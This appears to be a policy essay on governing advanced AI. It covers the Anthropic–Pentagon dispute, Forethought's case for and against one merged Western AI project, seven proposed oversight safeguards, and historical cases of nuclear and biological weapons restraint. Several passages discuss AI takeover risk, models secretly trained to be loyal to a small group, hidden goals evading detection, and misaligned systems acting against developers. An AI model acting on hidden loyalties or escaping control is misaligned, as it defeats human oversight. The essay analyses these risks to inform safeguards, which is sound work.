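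The result so far is mixed. Anthropic refused a direct demand from the defense secretary, won one of its two cases, and sold shares to the public two months after losing the other. A Chinese company that defied the party like this could expect much worse. But the appeals court ruled more than six months after the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal, and about three weeks after the 180-day period ended.

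The Pentagon can also buy AI from companies that accept its terms, so one careful supplier's restrictions cannot keep the armed forces from using AI in ways that supplier opposes if another company sells a good enough model without them. Limits that apply to every supplier would have to come from Congress or the Pentagon's own rules.

By October, Anthropic, which had refused Hegseth, had reportedly agreed to the NSA's request for a pause. It may simply have found that request more reasonable. But courts can review an order or a ban, whereas a request that a company accepts never reaches them. Other companies may be more inclined to accept such requests after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The courts are therefore probably better at limiting government control than government influence.

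### Whether one Western project would be safer

A government that could merge its AI companies might still be wise not to. In its essay, Forethought concludes that a merger would probably concentrate power and reduce racing between Western companies. It could not tell whether racing with China and model theft would become more or less likely.

A merger might reduce racing between Western developers less than it appears, because teams within one project can compete too. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the country's computers could lengthen the American lead and give the project more time to stop and test its models when they became dangerous. But a single project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might merge its own developers in response. If the United States is six months ahead and gains four more from pooling, but China gains five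 from its own merger, the American lead shrinks to five months.

The project might not use a longer lead to slow down either. If the government had created it to beat China, politicians would find it harder to justify a pause. China might also try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan.

The argument about power has three parts. A single project would hold more resources than any company does now, with no domestic competitor to expose its mistakes. The rest of the world would probably have less access to advanced AI, because no rival would be trying to sell it. And the project would work more closely with the government, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to several. Forethought worries that a small group could use such a project to seize power, perhaps by training its models to be secretly loyal to them. A shortage of independent experts would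 make an unintended hidden goal as hard to discover as a secret loyalty.

A government could create checks and balances within a centralized project, or let companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. Forethought thinks these measures would be less reliable than competition between AI developers because the government could reverse them. If a state monopoly withheld its best models, it would not lose customers to rivals the way a company would.

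A single project would have fewer systems to protect and better access to the government's help, but it would be a more tempting target and might have more staff and buildings than all the separate companies together. Forethought expects a merged project to be better at keeping out weaker thieves than at keeping out China, which has great resources and would be even more determined to steal the models. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report in which the research group RAND says that companies may be unable to stop theft by determined states without government help. But the government could give that help to several companies.

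Forethought tentatively opposes a merger, assuming that it would not greatly reduce the risk of AI takeover. The size of the reduction depends partly on how likely a takeover is to begin with. Suppose a merger cuts that risk by a fifth but adds 3 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. If the original takeover risk is 5%, the merger cuts it by only one point and is a mistake, but if the original risk is 30%, the merger cuts it by six points and is worthwhile. Forethought puts the danger from misalignment below 10% and says that many others put it higher.

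The case for one project is strongest if regulation can't restrain several companies, if only one project could have good enough security, and if China could not speed up much in response. Forethought admits that it might be wrong about each of these. The case on regulation has become stronger since Forethought's essay was first published in 2024. Forethought thought then that governments could quite feasibly regulate the harmful effects of racing, but the main federal response to the incidents of 2026 was the voluntary accord. The race models also favor a single developer, though only if it has no foreign rival. If Chinese developers are just a few months behind, the leaders of even a merged project might not feel able to pause for long.

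Forethought disputes the view that the United States will inevitably have a single project because only one will be able to afford the largest training runs. It argues that a second company can still make a profit if the market's revenue is more than twice the cost of building the AI. For instance, if development costs each company $50 billion and customers pay $120 billion in total, two companies that split the market equally would each make $10 billion. The government could also require a company whose lead was growing to sell cheap access to its models, or to sell competitors the weights of somewhat weaker ones.

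Others expect the government to merge the companies for national security reasons. Forethought answers that the government could get what it needs through contracts and partnerships. Events in 2026 support this so far, since the NSA apparently obtained its pause without owning or merging any companies.

Forethought thinks the quality of the arrangement matters more than the number of projects, and it suggests two compromises. A central project could do only the basic training and safety tests, then share models close to its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, separate companies could develop AI but need a central body's approval to train much more capable models. The second arrangement seems better for preventing a takeover because it keeps independent experts at work and adds an inspector who can block training.

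### Safeguards for a single project

If the United States centralized AI development, it would need to replace some of the scrutiny that competitors now provide. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether it should centralize, but draws on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance to propose seven safety features for such a project.

Several of the features are meant to get bad news to people who can act on it. Technical teams would report on their models at regular intervals, whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities, and each time "effective compute" (the amount of computing combined with improvements in algorithms) grew by a set factor. In 2025, OpenAI's safety framework called for tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a hundredfold increase, those rules would trigger six,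 three and two rounds of tests, respectively.

For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to warn the president of urgent threats. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. With a similar channel, what OpenAI's staff saw in May 2026 might have reached someone with the authority to stop the tests.

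Staff who thought the project was unsafe could also use a formal dissent channel. A representative would argue their case to keep them anonymous, and the project would have to resolve the disagreement, not just record it. Stronger whistleblower laws would protect people who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

Other features would make the project easier to stop. Technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause, and the project would have to show that it was safe before moving to each new stage. A board of technical experts could veto training new models or giving existing ones wider permissions, and it would limit how far AI could take over the project's research. Congress would give the board its authority by law, so the director could not simply overrule it. Internal auditors would check how the project managed its risks, and a separate team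 would estimate the probability of catastrophe.

The last two features concern other countries. One division would track rivals' progress and plan for crises such as the theft of a model or an attempt by insiders to seize power. Another group would develop ways to verify that countries were keeping to an agreement to limit AI, which would make a pause easier.

In the earlier example of a state project with five independent critics, the chance of an effective warning was 50%, largely because the director might suppress it. If the dissent channel and the board cut the chance of suppression from 40% to 10%, the chance of an effective warning would rise to 75%.

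The main weakness is that every safeguard would depend on the government running the project. Forethought asked what would stop a central project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power, and had seen no plan that came close to an adequate answer. An independent board would also find it harder to recruit experts if most people who understood the latest models worked for the project.

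### How a democracy's project would differ from an autocracy's

An autocracy could copy all seven features on paper. In a democracy, people outside the project would have a better chance of enforcing them.

Congress could question the leaders of a central AI project, refuse them money or change the law, but secrecy would weaken this oversight. US law already allows the president to tell only eight members of Congress about the most sensitive covert operations. If a similar rule applied to the AI project, a handful of politicians with few technical advisers would be overseeing a very complex technology.

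Elections also replace the people in charge. A new president has good reason to look for a predecessor's mistakes and no reason to protect the project's old director, while the head of a dictator's project might keep the ruler's trust for decades. But a new government can also remove safeguards. In January 2025, President Trump revoked a Biden order that had required companies to share the results of safety tests on their largest models. The next president will take office in January 2029, but AI companies expect to finish handing their research over to AI in 2027 or 2028, so the most important decisions may come before voters can change the leadership.

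Staff in a democracy can resign and speak publicly, as OpenAI's employees did when they told Reuters about the German wiki. A central project would make both harder. An engineer who distrusts one AI company can now join another, but a central project would have no domestic competitor. Revealing classified information is a crime. Security clearance requirements could also exclude many of the foreign experts AI companies now employ. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers could even lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

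People who left an American project would still be much safer than those who left a project in a harsh dictatorship. They could say publicly that they had resigned over safety, without revealing how the models worked, and take the details to members of Congress with the right clearances. A project that threatened to prosecute them even for this would lose one of the few sources of warning that did not depend on its director.

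## Restraint with dangerous weapons in democracies and autocracies

If elections, free speech and independent experts make governments more careful, democracies should have held back from earlier dangerous technologies more than autocracies did. Nuclear weapons are the best test, because many countries could have built them and political scientists have recorded which ones tried. Biological and autonomous weapons add a few more cases.

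### Which governments sought nuclear weapons

Early statistical studies found that the type of government made little difference to whether countries sought nuclear weapons. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, Singh and Way (2004) used hazard models to estimate a country's chance, in a given year, of first reaching each of three stages: exploring the nuclear option, pursuing a weapon and acquiring one. Economic development, outside threats, the lack of a great power's protection and weak ties to the world economy were all associated with going further. A country's score on a standard scale of democracy had no clear effect on whether it explored the option or pursued a weapon.

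Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke reached a similar result in 2007 with their own list of nuclear programs. They found that democracy had a negligible effect both on whether a country had a program and on whether it ended up with a weapon. Matthew Kroenig, however, found that democracies were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, perhaps because the weapons can be popular with voters, as they have been in France and India.

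Way later came to think that such studies had compared the wrong groups. *Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks 2014) separates personal dictatorships, where one leader dominates the whole state, from autocracies in which a party or a group of officers can restrain the leader. A 2012 draft of the paper measured personal rule for most of the period from 1946 to 2009 with eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces and whether high office depended on his favor. Stalin and Mao count as personal dictators, but their successors Khrushchev and Jiang Zemin do not.

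Way and Weeks ran their analysis twice, once with each earlier study's dates for nuclear programs:

| | Singh and Way's dates (updated) | Jo and Gartzke's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years in which personal dictatorships were pursuing nuclear weapons | 7.0% | 5.4% |
| The same share for all other governments | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds for personal dictatorships compared with others, after adjusting for threats, military resources and wealth | 4.95 times | 6.11 times |
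| Programs started | 17 | 15 |

A comparison of democracies with all autocracies can easily miss this. Suppose that 3% of democracies are seeking nuclear weapons, along with 7% of personal dictatorships and 2% of other autocracies. If a fifth of autocracies are personal dictatorships, then 3% of autocracies overall are seeking the weapons, exactly the same as for democracies. (These percentages are invented.)

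Way and Weeks also objected to the factors that earlier studies had adjusted for. Personal dictators get into more conflicts, and conflicts make nuclear weapons more attractive, so adjusting for conflicts removes part of the effect of personal dictatorship. They instead measured threat by the number of neighboring countries, which a dictator can't easily change. Adding conflicts back in made little difference, and personal dictators were still more likely to seek nuclear weapons.

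Part of the difference comes from dictators' slow progress rather than greater eagerness for the weapons. By Singh and Way's dates, Libya pursued nuclear weapons from 1970 to 2003 without getting one, which adds more than 30 years to the dictators' total. When Way and Weeks counted only the start of programs, personal dictatorships were about 2.5 times as likely as other governments to start one in a given year, in one version of the analysis. That difference is still large, but it was not statistically significant at the 5% level in every version.

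### Why one-man rule might matter

A dictator who fears foreign intervention could build a strong army, but the army might then overthrow him. Saddam Hussein was so afraid of a coup that he restricted communication even between senior officers, which made it almost impossible for them to plan operations or train together. Nuclear weapons avoid this problem because scientists build them, and scientists are in no position to stage a coup. Rulers may want to automate their armies for much the same reason.

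Personal dictators also have fewer people around them who can block their decisions. Senior members of a ruling party can remove a leader whose projects cost too much, as the Soviet party's did to Khrushchev in 1964. Nobody could stop North Korea's rulers from spending large sums on nuclear weapons in the 1990s while many of their people starved.

These findings support a narrower version of Harari's argument. The "single paranoid individual" he describes is much more like Saddam than like a politburo whose members watch one another. China's type of autocracy therefore matters a great deal for AI, because China is the only autocracy with developers near the frontier. The data end in 2009, when China's top leaders still shared power and retired on schedule. Xi Jinping has since abolished the limit on presidential terms and concentrated authority in himself, so China is probably closer to the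 dangerous type now than it was then.

But the cause may be the leaders rather than the institutions. Way and Weeks note that people with extreme, even tyrannical, personalities often create personal dictatorships. Such a person might want nuclear weapons under any system, while a cautious successor with the same unchecked power might not.

### How fragile the statistics are

With so few programs, a few historical judgments can change the result. If personal dictatorships made up a fifth of all governments and started 7 of the 17 programs, they would be 2.8 times as likely as other governments to start one. If historians then decided that two of those seven leaders had shared power with a party, the figure would drop to 1.7.

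Such disagreements are common. Singh and Way list Egypt and Libya among the countries that pursued nuclear weapons, but Jo and Gartzke do not. Way and Weeks do not count Iran as a personal dictatorship even under Ayatollah Khomeini, although many scholars would. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, complained that researchers rarely test whether their findings hold up with different dates for when countries pursued nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks ran that test and also tried leaving out North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya one at a time. The link with personal dictatorship remained each time, so their result is more robust than most in this field.

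In 2016, Mark Bell used newer statistical methods to test 31 factors that researchers had linked to nuclear proliferation, and found that none consistently explained or predicted it. Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, largely agree with him and repeat his warning that a weak correlation does not prove that a factor has no effect. The early studies therefore can't rule out that democracy encourages restraint. The political scientist Kaplow has found that the causes of proliferation changed over the nuclear age, so a pattern from the 1960s may not hold even for nuclear weapons today.

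Foreign pressure also makes the record harder to interpret. Shymanska (2018), in *The "Double Standard" of Nonproliferation*, found that the United States usually pushed autocracies to give up their nuclear ambitions and tended to spare democracies, especially friendly ones. Autocracies may therefore have had less choice about giving up their programs, and democracies may have faced fewer consequences for keeping theirs.

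### Biological weapons

Biological weapons are the clearest case of a democracy holding back while an autocracy went ahead. On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and do only defensive research, such as work on vaccines. He extended the policy to toxins a few months later. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning these weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history.

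Nixon had several reasons for giving up biological weapons. A government review had concluded that they were of little military use because they acted slowly, depended on the weather and might infect the side that used them. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons were also cheap, so poorer countries might learn from American research how to build a weapon that could kill millions.

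Scientists helped bring about the review and shape its conclusions. About 5,000 of them signed a petition in 1967 asking for a change in policy on chemical and biological weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, made the case directly to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, whom he knew from Harvard. The public was also angry about the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and about the deaths of thousands of sheep in Utah in 1968 after the army tested nerve gas nearby.

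But Nixon gave up the weapons his generals valued least. He kept the right to use tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were then using and which had caused much of the protest. The renunciation therefore shows that scientists and protesters can persuade a democratic government to give up a weapon it hardly needs, but not that they can persuade it to give up one it relies on.

The United States had also run its biological weapons program, mostly in secret, for more than 25 years before Nixon ended it. In 1950, the navy sprayed bacteria it believed to be harmless over San Francisco to see how they would spread, and residents did not find out until the 1970s. In 1975, a Senate committee discovered that a CIA official had disobeyed Nixon by keeping about 11 grams of shellfish poison, enough to kill thousands of people.

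The Soviet biological weapons program employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The American biologist Matthew Meselson thought this explanation plausible in the 1980s, but later led the team that disproved it. The outside world learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

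The Soviet Union was able to keep its biological weapons program secret partly because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Some Soviet officials later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Because American society was open, they had good evidence that the US government had converted its main biological weapons center partly to cancer research, but this apparently did not convince them.

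This program doesn't fit Way and Weeks's pattern neatly. It grew under Leonid Brezhnev, who shared power with other party leaders rather than ruling as a personal dictator, as Stalin had. Collective rule may make an autocracy less likely to seek nuclear weapons, but it did not stop this vast secret program, which broke a treaty.

### Democracies that built and used nuclear weapons

The United States, a democracy, built the first nuclear weapons and is the only country that has used them in war. The Manhattan Project spent about $2 billion, and nearly all the members of Congress who voted for the money did not know what it was for. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in the war effort, asked about the project and agreed not to investigate it. He received his first full briefing in April 1945, thirteen days after he became president. A little over three months later, the United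 States destroyed Hiroshima and then Nagasaki, killing more than 100,000 people.

The Manhattan Project's scientists had much less influence than Meselson did a generation later. In July 1945, Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan unless the United States first made its surrender terms public and Japan refused them. The petition apparently never reached Truman. Joseph Rotblat left the project for reasons of conscience after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb, but he could not tell the public why. In 1969, by contrast, scientists could organize openly, and the outcome of a major war did not depend on the decision about biological weapons.

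More openness might not have prevented the atomic bombings of 1945, since 85% of Americans approved of them in a poll that August. The case also doesn't show that democracies are less restrained than autocracies, because no autocracy has ever been at war while it alone had nuclear weapons.

Five of the nine countries with nuclear weapons are usually counted as democracies: the United States, Britain, France, India and Israel. The American stockpile peaked at more than 31,000 warheads in 1967, two years before Nixon gave up biological weapons. In 1947, a small committee of British ministers decided to build a bomb, meeting without the knowledge of most of the cabinet. Elections have replaced many leaders in these five countries, but all five still have nuclear weapons.

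### Governments that gave up the bomb

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had six finished bombs when President F. W. de Klerk decided to dismantle them around the start of 1990. At that time only the white minority had full political rights. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Think Again*, neither the public nor parliament had known the weapons existed. De Klerk told them in March 1993, about a year before the first election in which all South Africans could vote.

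South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs when the Cold War was ending, foreign troops were leaving Angola, and the government wanted to escape its isolation. Many observers also suspect that the government did not want to leave the bombs to one led by Nelson Mandela's African National Congress. If so, the approach of democracy encouraged disarmament, but only because the outgoing rulers feared whom the voters would elect.

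Other countries fit no simple pattern either. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned secret nuclear weapons programs under authoritarian governments. Sweden and Switzerland did so as democracies, but without public debate. Before its transition to democracy, Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and democratization then made the agreement harder to carry out.

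Democracies may be better at keeping promises. Way and Weeks cite research that found democracies' commitments under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to be more durable. But countries choose whether to join, and CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that some joined gladly because they had never wanted nuclear weapons. Their compliance is weak evidence of how the treaty would affect a country that did want them. The same caution applies to compliance by AI companies that sign voluntary safety agreements.

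### Autonomous weapons

Governments are now deciding how far to restrain weapons that choose and attack targets without a human operator. On November 21, 2026, after five days of talks in Geneva, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years drawing up an international instrument on these weapons. Some countries objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "elaborate" the instrument instead, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). They did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

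Most governments wanted a stronger result than the conference produced. Midway through, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty within a year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report, attributes the weaker result to Russian objections. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to the Science Diplomat.

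The position of the United States, the world's most powerful democracy, was therefore closer to Russia's than to that of most other democracies. Military strength seems to explain the two countries' positions better than their political systems do, since both have the technology and would lose something by accepting limits. The seven countries that led the push for limits are all democracies, but none is a leading developer of autonomous weapons, so they would give up little.

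The convention's rules make a strong agreement unlikely in any case, because every party has to consent. Even if each of the 128 parties independently had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all of them would accept it is only 28%. The convention has produced no new limits on weapons in the past 30 years.

The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programs together. DefenseScoop reported that an internal memo of November 30 sets a target for the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027, about a year before the Geneva process is due to finish. A single command could make it easier to enforce limits on these weapons. But its budget, staff and plans will depend on the weapons, which will make strict limits harder to accept.

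### How far the comparison with AI holds

Advanced AI differs from these weapons in several ways that affect how easily a government can hold back:

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main developers | States | States | Private companies |
| Ordinary customers | None for the bomb itself | None for the weapon itself | Businesses and the general public |
| Main danger | Deliberate use | Deliberate use or a leak | Misuse, or a system acting against its developer's wishes |
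| What inspectors can find | Reactors and enrichment plants, which are hard to hide | Laboratories that can pass as civilian | Large data centers, but not easily what runs in them |

Nixon and de Klerk could each end a program with one decision because the state owned it. No leader could do that for AI, which many companies in several countries are developing. These companies would also lose their main source of income if they stopped, while the weapons Nixon gave up had no buyers. Even a company that wants to slow down faces pressure from its rivals, and Anthropic dropped its promises to pause even if others continued.

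Countries with strong ties to the world economy have been less likely to seek nuclear weapons, perhaps because they had more to lose from sanctions. Trade may have the opposite effect on AI, because countries want to sell it, which gives a trading nation a reason to develop it faster.

The most important difference between nuclear weapons and misaligned AI is that a bomb has no goals of its own. The proliferation studies measure whether a government wanted a weapon, whereas a takeover by misaligned AI would be a failure of control that no government wanted. A country could be eager for AI and still handle it carefully, or adopt it slowly and handle it carelessly, and a record of which governments sought the bomb doesn't distinguish these cases.

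Weapons accidents are a closer comparison to AI misalignment. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted, because they had misunderstood a reaction in the fuel. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The physicists knew the test was extremely dangerous and still got it badly wrong, much as AI developers might. The world learned of the contamination within weeks, after the boat's crew returned to Japan and newspapers there reported their illness. By contrast, when anthrax leaked from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979, officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat for 13 years. The comparison favors open societies, although the American accident was exposed by the foreign press.

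The combined sample consists of only 15 to 17 nuclear program starts, about as many decisions to abandon one, one pair of rival biological programs and one country that used nuclear weapons in war. These cases also influenced each other, since the Soviet Union sought the bomb largely because the United States had it. The evidence therefore gives little support to the view that democracies are naturally more careful with dangerous technology, but it doesn't refute that view either.

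One lesson that still seems likely to apply to AI is that secrecy can remove much of a democracy's advantage. American scientists influenced policy in 1969, when they could organize and speak in public, but had almost no influence in 1945. An American AI project that classified most of its work would put its staff in a position closer to Szilard's than to Meselson's.

Agreements also need some way to catch cheating. The biological weapons convention had none, and one of its main sponsors broke it from the start. Kaplow found that members of the nuclear treaty system were more likely to seek weapons when others had recently committed more violations. If AI companies or governments agree to slow down, a cheater might gain an advantage by going undetected, but several known violations could lead everyone else to abandon the agreement.

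Rulers also need to believe they will survive giving up a source of power. The Wilson Center's *Nuclear Weapons in International Politics* notes that two dictators who ended their nuclear programs later lost both their regimes and their lives. This gives other autocrats a personal reason to keep theirs. A dictator who relied on AI to watch his generals might likewise be afraid to switch it off, even after he began to distrust it.
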